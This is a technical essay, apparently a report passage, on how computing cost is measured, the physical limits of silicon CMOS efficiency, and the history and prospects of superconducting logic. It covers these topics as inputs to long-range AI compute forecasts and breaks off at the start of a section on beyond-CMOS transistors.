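# Computing hardware beyond silicon and the difficulty of forecasting its gains

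## How computing cost is measured and how far silicon can still go

Almost all digital computing runs on silicon chips built in CMOS, the standard way of making digital circuits from pairs of silicon transistors. For decades engineers have proposed other machines to replace or supplement these chips. Some keep digital switches but make them from other materials, such as superconductors or carbon nanotubes. Others compute with analog currents inside a memory array, with light, or with quantum states. Reversible machines are meant to avoid the heat that ordinary logic gives off, and thermodynamic machines use thermal noise to compute. Most of these proposals came with an estimate of a large speedup, usually made before anyone had built a complete machine.

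The estimates matter outside engineering because long-range AI forecasts need a price for computation twenty or thirty years ahead. A forecaster who knows how much computation a future system would need must still estimate when someone could afford it, and that date can shift by decades depending on how long costs keep falling. Forecasters can extend silicon's past cost trend and use physics to estimate where it will stop, but the price in 2045 may depend on a machine that nobody has built.

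### Units and silicon's recent record

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. A FLOP is an operation on floating-point numbers (the computer's version of scientific notation), and FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. Engineers now measure energy per operation in picojoules (pJ, 10^-12 joules) or femtojoules (fJ, 10^-15 joules). Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of hardware, and people usually calculate it from the maker's peak specifications. Forecasters want to know the cost per operation, which is the money spent on hardware, power and upkeep divided by the number of useful operations obtained. The inverse of this cost is operations per dollar, and its halving time is the number of years the cost takes to fall by half. A new machine can improve greatly on one of these measures and very little on another.

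The best recent data on price-performance come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It combined sales and price estimates for 24 AI chips and found that, after inflation, the average dollar spent on them bought about 49% more performance each year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). At that rate, the price of hardware with a given speed halves every 1.7 years.

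Price-performance grew at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved from Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 chip) to its Blackwell generation (the GB200 and GB300). Three years of data with one big change of generation are a weak basis for extrapolation. Epoch's longer comparison gives the same overall rate, but it uses only two data points. The GB300 gives about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 of 2016, which over nine years is also 49% a year.

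Epoch measures computing in bit-operations, multiplying each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the number format. A chip that does 8-bit arithmetic at twice its 16-bit rate therefore gets the same score in both formats. By the end of 2025, the average dollar bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, or 1.75 × 10^11 eight-bit operations per second. A chip that runs at full speed for four years (about 1.26 × 10^8 seconds) therefore yields 2.2 × 10^19 eight-bit operations per dollar, and one that is busy half the time yields about 10^19.

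The figure of 10^19 operations per dollar counts only the price of the accelerator card, and leaves out the server, network, building, electricity and staff. Epoch used the price customers pay for Nvidia's chips, which includes Nvidia's margin, but for Google's own TPU chips it used what Google pays its manufacturing partners. This is partly why Google's TPU v6e comes out at 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, over two and a half times the average. The 50% utilisation is also an assumption, and can be badly wrong.

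### Peak speed and delivered speed

A chip has to fetch numbers before it can multiply them, so memory bandwidth can limit its speed. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use the roofline model to calculate this limit. In the model, attainable speed is the smaller of the peak speed and B × I, where B is memory bandwidth in bytes per second and I is the number of operations the task performs per byte fetched.

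A chip similar to an H100, with a peak of 10^15 operations a second and the ability to read 3 × 10^12 bytes a second, must do about 330 operations per byte to reach that peak. A language model writing for a single user produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read every weight (a learned number) and use it in one multiplication and one addition. With two-byte weights, that is one operation per byte, so the chip runs at about 0.3% of its peak. Operators recover much of the loss by serving many users at once, because the chip can then read the weights once for all of them. It must still read each user's stored context, the key-value cache, separately.

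Two chips with equal peak speed can differ a great deal in useful output. In November 2026, Li proposed an index for Epoch that counts memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, applies the index to chip sales and reports that capacity for agentic inference (running models that act over many steps) grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Peak speed alone would have understated the growth in agentic capacity by a factor of nearly 1.8.

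Benchmarks on real workloads can widen the gap further. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI hardware and models, replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a machine and counts how many agents it can sustain at a set speed. *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a 20-fold lead for the GB300 on that test. In Epoch's data, the GB300's peak speed per dollar is 2.3 times the H100's. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because the benchmark's main measure is agents per megawatt, but they would lead a buyer to quite different conclusions.

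Peak figures can also overstate the efficiency of hardware in use. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts sustained energy efficiency about an order of magnitude below the peak figure for Nvidia's B200, because real work includes data movement, network traffic, cooling and idle time. The speed that a fixed set of chips delivers also depends on how work is divided among them. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* cites Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, which assigns the memory-heavy phase of running a model to one group of chips and the arithmetic-heavy phase to another. This raises utilisation without changing peak FLOP/s.

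### The end of Dennard scaling and the routes that remain

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, determines whether current can pass between the other two. Switching means charging and discharging a small capacitance C at a voltage V, which uses about CV² of energy.

For some thirty years chipmakers exploited that formula through Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. Halving every dimension of a transistor, along with its voltage, halves the capacitance and cuts V² to a quarter, so each switch takes an eighth of the energy. Four times as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch twice as fast. Heat per square millimetre is therefore unchanged (4 × 2 × 1/8 = 1), and the chip does eight times the work for the same power.

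Dennard scaling, in which voltage fell as transistors shrank, ended in the mid-2000s. A transistor with too small a voltage swing never turns fully off, because even an ideal one needs 60 millivolts at room temperature to cut its current tenfold. Supply voltages have stuck at roughly 0.7 volts. Capacitance still shrinks, as *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) points out, so each new generation still saves energy per switch. But halving the dimensions at constant voltage only halves that energy, and also doubling the clock speed would quadruple the heat per square millimetre. Designers therefore stopped raising clock speeds and added more processing cores. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, cites John Hennessy and David Patterson's 2018 Turing lecture, which said that the speed of a single processor thread grew 52% a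 year in the 1980s and 3% a year by 2018.

Gains in energy efficiency slowed less. Operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that, according to earlier work cited in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every 2.4 years, and attributed nearly all of that growth to new chips.

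Silicon can still improve in several ways. The oldest is to increase density, but shrinking transistors further will add little. The industry's 2022 roadmap, as reported by Ho and colleagues, projects that the spacing between transistor gates will fall from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. If both directions shrank equally, density would rise by a factor of 1.6 in fifteen years. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* fitted a model to 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, using transistor size and number of cores as its two variables. It forecast a plateau between 2027 and 2035 at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. The forecast leaves out chips stacked in three dimensions and tensor cores, the blocks of a modern GPU that only multiply matrices. The second omission matters a lot because an H100 with its tensor cores already reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so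 useful work could keep growing after 32-bit performance levels off.

Lowering numerical precision has produced the largest gains in AI. The size of a simple multiplier circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, so going from 16 bits to 4 can cut the energy of a multiplication by a factor of about 16. Patel and Singh describe methods that reduce a model's weights to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. The intermediate values are harder to reduce, because in models beyond about 6.7 billion parameters a few of them are some hundred times larger than the rest, which makes a simple 8-bit scheme too inaccurate. Precision can only be lowered so far, so a forecaster who extends a trend that includes the move from 16 bits to 4 is wrongly assuming that a one-time gain can be repeated.

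Packaging can reduce the energy needed to move data by stacking memory close to the logic, which shortens the wires. In Ho and colleagues' summary of modern chips, a 16-bit floating-point operation takes about 150 fJ, while reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 pJ. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes around 500 times as much energy as operating on it. Stacking also makes the chip depend on specialised memory, which has been scarce since 2025. Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency, which expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

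Specialised chips can also bring large gains in ordinary silicon. In an example Peake takes from Hennessy and Patterson, Google's first TPU ran neural networks with 29 times the throughput and 80 times the energy efficiency of a general-purpose processor. Even AI chips still carry some of the overhead of general-purpose design. Ho and colleagues divide the H100's 80 billion transistors by the number of 16-bit operations it performs per clock tick and get about 148,000 transistors per operation, whereas a bare 16-bit multiplier needs perhaps 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit work, it uses about ten times as many transistors as the multipliers alone would need, with the extra going to control, flexibility and other functions. Companies are still pursuing specialisation. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's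 own chip had benchmark results ahead of the GB300's.

The most extreme version of this approach is a chip with one model's weights hardwired into its circuits. The chip never has to fetch weights, because each one is a fixed pattern of wires or read-only cells beside the circuit that uses it. The owner cannot load a new model, so they have to recover the chip's cost before the model goes out of date. Because the chip is still CMOS, it sets a higher standard for exotic hardware to meet in comparisons with silicon.

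### The Landauer limit and the CMOS ceiling

Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary logic, which erases bits as it computes. When a memory cell that may hold a 0 or a 1 is reset to 0, its possible states fall from two to one, so its entropy drops by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, which at temperature T requires at least kT ln 2 of heat. This is the Landauer limit. At 300 kelvin it is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10^-21, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but their ranges are far too wide for this to matter.) The limit applies to erasure, and reversible computing, covered in a later section, tries to compute without erasing.

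An H100 at its peak spends about 7 × 10^-13 joules on a 16-bit operation, some 240 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. That ratio says very little about CMOS, because an operation switches many transistors and each needs a safety margin against thermal noise. Ho and colleagues tried to work out how much of the gap CMOS could close. They write the energy per operation as a sum of two terms, one for transistors and one for wires:

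E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

In the first term, Q is the heat from one transistor switch and N is the number of switches per operation. Reliable storage takes one or two orders of magnitude more energy than the Landauer limit, so the estimate uses a range for Q of 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules. The range for N is based on a 4-bit multiplier, which takes roughly 300 transistors. About a tenth of those switch at any moment, so N is at least 30, and control circuits could raise it to 3,000. In the second term, C is the capacitance per unit length of wire, L is the length of wire per switch, and V is the supply voltage, assumed to be 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The number of wires charged has the same range as N. The estimate omits leakage current, which was checked and found to be small in most cases.

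Most of the uncertainty comes from the wire term. Multiplying out the ranges gives between about 2 × 10^13 and 10^19 operations per joule for wires alone. (The upper end in the paper's table is ten times lower than its inputs imply.) Ho and colleagues draw values at random across all the ranges and get a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, or 2.9 × 10^14 at 16 bits, which is about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five. Dividing and multiplying 207 by five gives roughly the "50 to 1000x" they use to summarise the result. This range extends one standard deviation either side of the central estimate, so under their model there is about a one in three chance that the true ceiling lies outside it.

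At the 1.34-fold yearly growth of recent supercomputers, a 50-fold gain over the H100 would take about 13 years, a 207-fold gain 18 years and a 1,000-fold gain 24 years. Counting from 2023, CMOS would run out of room for energy gains between 2036 and 2047, though progress would presumably slow well before it reached that limit.

Later papers give other numbers that are hard to compare. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the trend as already flattening towards a CMOS floor of around 100 fJ per operation. This is close to the energy that 16-bit arithmetic alone uses today, and about thirty times the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. *Predictive first-principles simulations* sets a target of 1 to 100 fJ for devices beyond digital CMOS, 100 to 10,000 times below today's system level. That puts today's system level at about 10 pJ, more than ten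 times what the H100's peak specification implies.

| Energy per operation | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Whole systems today, implied by *Predictive first-principles simulations* | 10 pJ |
| H100 at peak, 16-bit | 0.7 pJ |
| CMOS floor in *Neuromorphic Computing* | 100 fJ |
| Target for devices beyond digital CMOS | 1–100 fJ |
| CMOS ceiling of Ho and colleagues, 16-bit | 3.4 fJ |
| The same, 4-bit | 0.2 fJ |
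| Landauer limit, one bit erased | 0.000003 fJ |

The central estimate for CMOS falls within the range given for its successors. Part of the overlap comes from definitions, since Ho and colleagues count short wires near the arithmetic circuits but leave out main memory access. Still, a new device that uses, say, 10 fJ per operation might be competing with silicon that has reached the same figure.

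Ho and colleagues' ceiling applies only to digital, charge-based, mostly irreversible chips that keep memory and logic apart and contain no engineered nanomaterials. These conditions exclude most of the alternatives, including analog arrays, optics, reversible logic, computing in memory and carbon nanotubes.

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, already uses this ceiling in its economic forecasts. It multiplies 5 × 10^15 operations per joule by the joules a dollar would buy if electricity fell to one cent per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of its assumed present price, and gets about 10^24 FLOP per dollar. Spread over ten years, that is 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar, compared with a starting value of 10^18 based on the H100. The starting value is for 16-bit arithmetic, while the ceiling is for 4-bit. Using 16-bit arithmetic for both would lower the ceiling by a factor of about 16, and keeping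 electricity at its present price would lower it by another factor of ten.

### How a gain in one part shrinks in the whole

Suppose a fraction f of a machine's running time goes on one kind of work, and a new device does that work g times faster. The rest takes as long as before. The new total is (1 − f) + f/g of the old, so the whole machine speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/g)

Computer architects know this as Amdahl's law, and it applies to energy as well as time. However large g becomes, the result cannot exceed 1/(1 − f). *Predictive first-principles simulations* cites estimates that transistors and wires each account for up to half the energy of a modern chip. If the wires stayed the same, a switch that used no energy would make the chip at most twice as efficient.

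The hardwired chip shows how much f can depend on the task. Patel and Singh give 16 gigabytes for the weights of the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and 0.54 gigabytes for its cache at a context of about 4,000 tokens. If the machine serves one user and spends all its time reading memory, reading the weights takes 97% of that time, so f is 97% and hardwiring the weights could make the machine up to 31 times faster. At a context of 128,000 tokens, the cache grows to 17.2 gigabytes, f falls to 48%, and the same chip could make the machine at most 1.9 times faster.

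Money dilutes gains in the same way. If energy makes up a share s of total cost and efficiency rises k times, cost per operation falls by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With s = 0.1 and k = 100, this is 1.11, so a machine a hundred times as efficient, at the same hardware price per operation, would cut the cost of computing by a tenth.

An energy share of 0.1 is about right for the chips that take most of the spending. Ho and colleagues compare $3,000 of electricity over five years, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, with an H100 price of $30,000. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives power and price figures for a similar calculation over four years at the same tariff. An H100 at 700 watts and $25,000 uses about $2,450 of electricity, or 9% of the combined cost. A TPU v6e at 380 watts and $4,300 uses about $1,330, or 24%, so the hundredfold gain in energy efficiency would reduce its combined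 cost by a factor of 1.31. Including servers and buildings would lower both shares, and including cooling would raise them. The shares differ mostly because of chip price, which includes Nvidia's margin, and this suggests that energy would matter more if competition drove prices down. Energy is likely to matter more with time anyway, because price-performance is growing 49% a year and energy efficiency only 34%. At those rates, the ratio of energy cost to hardware cost doubles in six or seven years.

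The result changes where power supply limits construction. The number of operations a site can perform with a fixed number of megawatts is proportional to its chips' operations per joule, so chips a hundred times as efficient let it do a hundred times the work, if the owner can pay for them. Power capacity is slow to add. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data center at about two years, and Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centers' electricity use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to around 950 in 2030. When power is scarce, a megawatt is worth more to its holder than the electricity bill shows, and a forecaster should include that scarcity value in s. Even if that raised energy to half of all costs, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would cut the cost per operation by a factor of 1.98.

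## Superconducting logic from IBM's Josephson computer to today

Engineers have been trying to build computers from superconductors since the 1950s, so several old forecasts are available to check. A superconductor loses all electrical resistance below a critical temperature, which is about 9 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) for niobium, the usual metal in these circuits. Superconducting wires carry current without loss and superconducting switches give off very little heat, but the circuit has to stay at about 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium.

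### The Josephson junction as a switch

The switch is a Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by an insulating layer about a nanometre thick. Electrons in a superconductor move in pairs, and in 1962 Brian Josephson predicted that these pairs could tunnel through the layer with no voltage across it, up to a critical current I₀. If the current exceeds I₀, or a small magnetic field lowers I₀ below the current, a voltage of a few millivolts appears. Zero voltage can represent a 0 and the higher voltage a 1.

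Two equations describe the junction:

I = I₀ sin φ

V = (Φ₀/2π) × dφ/dt

Here φ is the difference in quantum phase between the two superconductors, and Φ₀, the magnetic flux quantum, is 2.07 × 10^-15 volt-seconds. A sine cannot exceed 1, so the pairs cannot carry more than I₀. A larger current makes φ rotate, which produces a voltage. Each full turn produces a voltage pulse with an area of exactly Φ₀, for example 2 millivolts for about a picosecond (10^-12 seconds). Real gates take longer because the junction is also a small capacitor that has to charge. *Josephson computer technology* (Hayakawa, 1986) reported a record of 4.2 picoseconds per gate and a typical power of a few microwatts, about a thousandth of what a semiconductor gate used.

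The low heat could also make computers faster. According to Hayakawa, signals travelling between parts took up more than 40% of a conventional computer's cycle. Gates that give off less heat can be placed closer together, which shortens the distance signals travel. Liquid helium could remove the heat from 10,000 to 100,000 of these gates on a chip 5 millimetres square.

The junctions in early designs latched, meaning that once a gate had switched to the voltage state, it stayed there after the input went away. Designers therefore powered the chips with alternating current, so that every gate would reset as the supply passed through zero. If the supply reversed too quickly, a gate sometimes entered the opposite voltage state without resetting. The probability of this failure, called punchthrough, rose exponentially with clock speed. Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen (2012), in *Superconductivity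 at IBM*, estimate that a large machine might have tolerated a cycle of 2 nanoseconds but probably not 1. The machine's cycle would therefore have been at least a hundred times longer than the time a gate took to switch, which was about 10 picoseconds.

### IBM's programme

IBM's first attempt to use superconductors began in 1956, when it put about 100 people to work on the cryotron, a switch in which the magnetic field of one wire destroys the superconductivity of another. IBM gave up in early 1965, when yields were still erratic and magnetic memory looked cheaper. By then an IBM researcher, Juri Matisoo, was using the project's abandoned equipment to make Josephson junctions, and in 1966 he reported a switch that worked in under a nanosecond.

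IBM built a programme around that result. Mody (2016), in *Between research and development*, recounts that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted faster machines for breaking Soviet codes and agreed in late 1972 to pay about a quarter of the cost. At its peak in the early 1980s the programme employed around 125 people and spent $20 million a year. Mody puts the total at roughly $250 million in 2016 dollars.

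Materials took up much of the effort. IBM's first junctions used lead alloys, which are soft and tended to fail after repeated trips between room temperature and 4 kelvin. Niobium is much tougher, but its natural oxide gave the junctions too much capacitance, and IBM left the choice between the two metals open for years. It eventually made good niobium junctions on the edges of thin films. By mid-1983 a pilot line was meeting most of its tolerance targets, with critical currents varying by 10 to 15% across suitable chips. This showed that critics had been wrong to argue for so long that nobody could control the junctions' thin barriers well enough to make computer chips.

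Memory was harder. IBM wanted a 4-kilobit cache with an access time of 1 nanosecond. Each cell would store a bit as a current circulating in a superconducting loop, with one flux quantum (Φ₀) of magnetic field inside. The loop's inductance multiplied by its current must be about Φ₀. Because of thermal noise at 4 kelvin, the critical current had to be at least about 100 microamps in practice, so the inductance had to be about 20 picohenries no matter how fine IBM made its wires. The loops could not shrink as silicon memory cells did, the circuits that read and wrote them had almost no margin for error, and IBM never got a robust design.

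The most complex Josephson system that IBM ran was a test of one critical path through a planned small computer. It had three chips, about ten levels of logic and a cycle of 3.7 nanoseconds (about 270 megahertz), close to the target of 300 megahertz. The cache was not ready, so a transmission line with a delay of 1 nanosecond took its place.

### The advantage IBM expected and the silicon it would have met

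People outside IBM compared the future Josephson computer with existing machines. In October 1982, *National Geographic* described a refrigerated supercomputer that would run 60 million instructions a second, ten times as many as the fast computers of the day. IBM's planners compared the technology with future silicon, which was the comparison that mattered commercially. In 1980, a committee under the physicist Emerson Pugh projected 15 years of progress in bipolar silicon, the fast transistor type in IBM's mainframes. It estimated that a Josephson chip could someday be three to six times as fast as the projected silicon at the same power.

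The committee was also more optimistic about silicon than the programme's founders had been, because chipmakers had kept shrinking circuits without the heat problems people had expected. Robert Gunther-Mohr, another IBM physicist, thought the study supported a factor of at most three, too little to justify the programme in its current form. At the end of 1980, 12 of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel it. Joseph Logue, who had voted to continue, blamed bad management and got two years to show what the technology could do.

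Pugh's second study, in 1983, was less favourable. Fixing punchthrough and noise would reduce speed, and the memory cells looked even less likely to shrink. IBM ended the programme on 23 September 1983. Gallagher and colleagues put silicon's progress first among the reasons. Even with a working memory, the expected lead over silicon was "a factor of three or so at introduction", and it would probably narrow after that.

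A threefold lead over silicon would not have lasted long. Single-thread processor speed grew 52% a year in the 1980s, and at that rate silicon would make up a factor of three in 2.6 years and a factor of six in 4.3. The rate is only a rough guide because it comes from microprocessors, which started well behind mainframes. Memory allows a more direct comparison. By about 1988 IBM had demonstrated a 5-kilobit silicon cache that worked at room temperature with an access time under a nanosecond. It was larger and faster than the Josephson cache that IBM had been unable to build.

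Josephson circuits kept their lead in single-gate speed far longer. In the late 1970s IBM had measured delays of 13 picoseconds per gate, which Gallagher and colleagues compare with those of 90-nanometre CMOS, in production from about 2004. Silicon took some 25 years to match the gate, but it beat the planned memory about five years after the cancellation. Pugh's committee had also studied bipolar silicon chips, which IBM replaced with CMOS in the early 1990s.

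Japan's programme helps to test Logue's complaint about management. The Japanese government funded Josephson computing from 1981 to 1989, and the laboratories chose niobium and niobium nitride. Hayakawa's group made a row of 1,024 junctions whose critical currents had a standard deviation of only 1.6%. It also built a 4-by-4-bit multiplier with 650 gates that took 1 nanosecond and used 210 microwatts, or about 0.2 picojoules per multiplication. NEC demonstrated a 1-kilobit memory in 1987, and Fujitsu demonstrated a 4-kilobit memory and a 4-bit microprocessor running at 1.1 gigahertz in 1988. The Japanese teams had solved the materials problem and made progress on memory but still concluded that they could not catch up with silicon, so better management at IBM would probably not have changed the outcome.

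### The NSA's forecast of 2005

By 2005, silicon clock speeds had stalled and a better kind of superconducting logic existed, called rapid single flux quantum (RSFQ) logic. In RSFQ, a damped junction emits one pulse of area Φ₀ and returns to zero voltage by itself. A pulse within a clock period represents a 1, and no pulse represents a 0. The circuits run on direct current, so they avoid punchthrough. Each switching event takes roughly I₀ × Φ₀ of energy, which is 2 × 10^-19 joules for 100 microamps.

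The NSA's *Superconducting Technology Assessment* (2005) set out a plan for building a supercomputer from superconducting logic. Laboratories had already made chips with over 60,000 junctions, at densities of about 100,000 per square centimetre. A simple circuit, a frequency divider, had run at 770 gigahertz, and a small processor with 6,300 junctions and seven instructions had run at 16 gigahertz. The panel's target for 2010 was a processor of about a million gates running at 50 gigahertz, with 1 to 3 million junctions per square centimetre and fast memory beside it. Design of a petaflop machine (10^15 FLOP/s) could then begin. The panel estimated the cost at $372 million to $437 million over five years. The upper figure included $125 million for chip manufacturing and $119 million for processors and memory.

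The panel consisted largely of superconductivity experts. Its chairman, John Pinkston, had followed IBM's programme for the NSA in the 1970s, as had Fernand Bedard and Nancy Welker, two of the other officials who signed its covering letter. The letter reported "no significant outstanding research issues", although the panel acknowledged that memory was regarded as the technology's critical weakness and proposed three ways to build it.

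Nobody had built the million-gate processor by 2010. The forecast depended on funding, and the panel had warned that industry would not develop the technology alone, so the missed date is weak evidence about whether the engineering plan was sound. It is easier to judge the NSA experts' conclusion, which lay behind the plan, that silicon would not deliver the performance the government needed. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner, a machine built from ordinary silicon processors, passed a petaflop, two years before design of the superconducting machine was due to start. Roadrunner reached that speed through parallelism, which the NSA's experts considered a poor answer for some of their workloads. They were right that clock speeds would stay low, and today's computers are still poorly suited to problems that need one very fast processor.

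### What cooling does to the gain

A refrigerator has to move heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature, about 300 kelvin. Removing heat Q from the cold side takes away entropy Q/4. The refrigerator must deliver at least that much entropy to the room, along with the work W that drives it, so (Q + W)/300 ≥ Q/4. Rearranging gives

W/Q ≥ (300 − 4)/4 = 74

Even a perfect refrigerator therefore uses 74 watts to remove one watt of heat. Very large helium plants, such as those at particle accelerators, use roughly 250 watts per watt removed, and a laboratory cooler that removes one or two watts uses several thousand.

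Suppose a superconducting chip needs a thousandth of the energy of a silicon chip for the same computation. For each joule the chip uses, its refrigerator uses another W/Q joules to remove the heat, so the gain in energy efficiency, including refrigeration, is 1,000/(1 + W/Q).

| Refrigerator | Watts per watt removed | Gain left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 74 | 13 |
| Very large helium plant | 250 | 4 |
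| Less efficient plant | 1,000 | 1 |
| Small laboratory cooler | 7,000 | 0.14 |

With the small cooler, the superconducting machine uses seven times as much electricity as the silicon one. Superconducting logic saves energy only in large installations, which makes it hard to start with a small product and grow.

Cooling a circuit lowers the Landauer limit in proportion to temperature, but the work done by even an ideal refrigerator cancels the saving. Johnson (2026), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, lists a circuit called the adiabatic quantum flux parametron at about 10^-21 joules per bit operation, which is below the room-temperature limit. Including the energy for ideal refrigeration raises the figure to 7.5 × 10^-20 joules, about 26 times that limit.

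The cables running to room temperature can add more heat than the chips. For one petaflop design, the NSA panel cited an estimate of several hundred watts from the circuits and more than that from the cables. Thinner cables would leak less heat, but RSFQ circuits run at millivolts, so a large machine needs thousands of amps, which require thick metal conductors. If the circuits give off 300 watts and the total heat is 1 kilowatt, a refrigerator that uses 250 watts to remove each watt brings the machine's consumption to 251 kilowatts. Silicon circuits that consumed a thousand times as much as the superconducting ones would use 300 kilowatts, so the gain falls from 1,000 to about 1.2.

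When energy is a tenth of total cost, even the fourfold gain in energy efficiency shown in the table lowers the cost per operation by a factor of only 1.08, excluding the cost of the refrigerator.

### Claims and hardware since 2024

The most developed current programme is at imec, a chip research centre in Belgium. It uses niobium titanium nitride instead of standard niobium because the compound survives processing above 420 °C, while niobium is limited to 200 °C, and allows features of 50 nanometres instead of 250 (Rouse, 2026). Factories can therefore use ordinary chipmaking steps on full-size 300-millimetre wafers.

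In December 2024, imec (2024) reported modelled gains for superconducting logic of 100 times in power efficiency and 10 to 100 times in performance over 7-nanometre CMOS, but it had built only wires, junctions and capacitors. The silicon in the comparison was already old, since AI chips of that generation went on sale in 2020. If silicon's energy efficiency keeps improving by 34% a year, a hundredfold lead over 2020 chips would be about a fivefold lead over 2030 chips.

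Reaching the hundredfold figure at the wall also requires cold hardware about 25,000 times as efficient as silicon, because the cooling plant uses 250 watts for each watt of heat it removes. Arithmetic alone is unlikely to provide that gain. A bare 16-bit multiplier has about 4,800 transistors, and a crude assumption is that a superconducting version would need one junction for each. If every junction switches once at 0.2 attojoules, a multiplication uses about 1 femtojoule in the cold and 240 femtojoules at the wall, compared with about 150 for modern silicon. If only a tenth of the junctions switch, the superconducting version uses about a sixth as much energy as silicon.

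Most of the saving would have to come from using less energy to move data, which imec's *The need for sustainable hardware* also emphasizes. Johnson gives 10^-19 joules for sending a bit along a superconducting line. With cooling, that is about 0.025 femtojoules, while a silicon machine uses around 5,000 femtojoules to read a bit from main memory. The comparison favors the superconductor because sending a bit is only part of reading it, but the gap is still enormous. The saving applies only to data already stored at low temperature.

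An imec presentation goes further and advertises AI at 10% of the total cost of ownership. Energy savings alone cannot deliver that, because a hundredfold gain in efficiency cuts total cost tenfold only if energy makes up 91% of it. The hardware would also have to become far cheaper per operation, and nobody yet knows what a superconducting processor costs to manufacture.

Fabrication is advancing. In September 2026 Electronics For You reported an imec circuit with three metal layers, wires 30 nanometres wide and 3.8 million junctions per square centimetre. That is slightly above the density in the NSA's roadmap for 2010. *Scaling NbTiN-based ac-powered Josephson digital to 400Mdevices/cm2* (Herr, Herr and colleagues, 2023) sets out a design for a 16-layer process with 400 million devices per square centimetre, about a hundred times the density of the imec circuit.

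Anna and Quentin Herr, who worked on that design, have since helped found Snowcap Compute, a California start-up. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Snowcap Compute raises 23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025), the company planned a first basic chip by the end of 2026 and full systems later. TechIntelPro's *Snowcap Compute launches with 23M to revolutionize AI and quantum computing* reports that the company promises 25 times the performance per watt of current chips. At silicon's recent rate of improvement, silicon chips would take 11 years from 2025 to match that, so a Snowcap system shipped in 2031 would have about four times the performance per watt of silicon chips at that time. The $23 million Snowcap raised is about 5 or 6% of what the NSA's panel thought the technology needed.

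Other designs use more silicon. Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips* describes a plan, announced on 1 December 2026, for proof-of-concept chips that combine CMOS with superconducting analog circuits and communicate using single photons.

Memory is still the weakest part. Rouse's slides show superconducting memory stacked above and below the logic, but this is still a plan. The new material, niobium titanium nitride, should help because very thin wires of it have a high kinetic inductance, which comes from the inertia of the moving electron pairs. A storage loop can therefore get the inductance it needs from a much shorter wire, which eases the problem that stopped IBM's cells from shrinking.

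Superconducting circuits are still far from dense enough to hold a large language model. At two junctions per bit, an optimistic assumption, a square centimetre at imec's 2026 density would hold about 240 kilobytes. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 16 gigabytes of weights, which would cover nearly 7 square metres. At the design density of 400 million devices per square centimetre, they would still take up 640 square centimetres. Until the circuits are dense enough, the weights have to stay in warmer, conventional memory, whose bandwidth already limits silicon chips.

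## New transistors and the carbon nanotube test

Most proposed replacements for the silicon transistor would work at room temperature, without refrigeration. Their designers usually keep ordinary digital logic and change only the switch. Researchers have proposed dozens of these beyond-CMOS devices, and many existed only as simulations or concepts when engineers first compared them with silicon.

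### How engineers rank switches that do not yet work

The Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, a US research programme, made an early comparison of new devices in 2010. Each research group supplied its own figures, and their assumptions sometimes differed widely. In *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking*, Intel researchers Nikonov and Young (2012) tried to make the comparison fair by applying one set of assumptions to 13 new devices and two kinds of silicon transistor. They also published their equations, inputs and code.

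In a tunnelling transistor, electrons tunnel through an energy barrier instead of using heat to get over it, so a smaller change in voltage can turn the transistor on and off. Ferroelectric transistors, which were added to the comparison in a later round, have a gate layer with a switchable electric polarisation that can amplify the gate voltage. Spin-based devices store a bit as the direction a tiny magnet points, and most keep the bit when the power is off.

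An ordinary transistor's switching time is CV/I and its switching energy is CV², where V is the supply voltage, I is the current that flows when the transistor is on, and C is the capacitance that this current has to charge.

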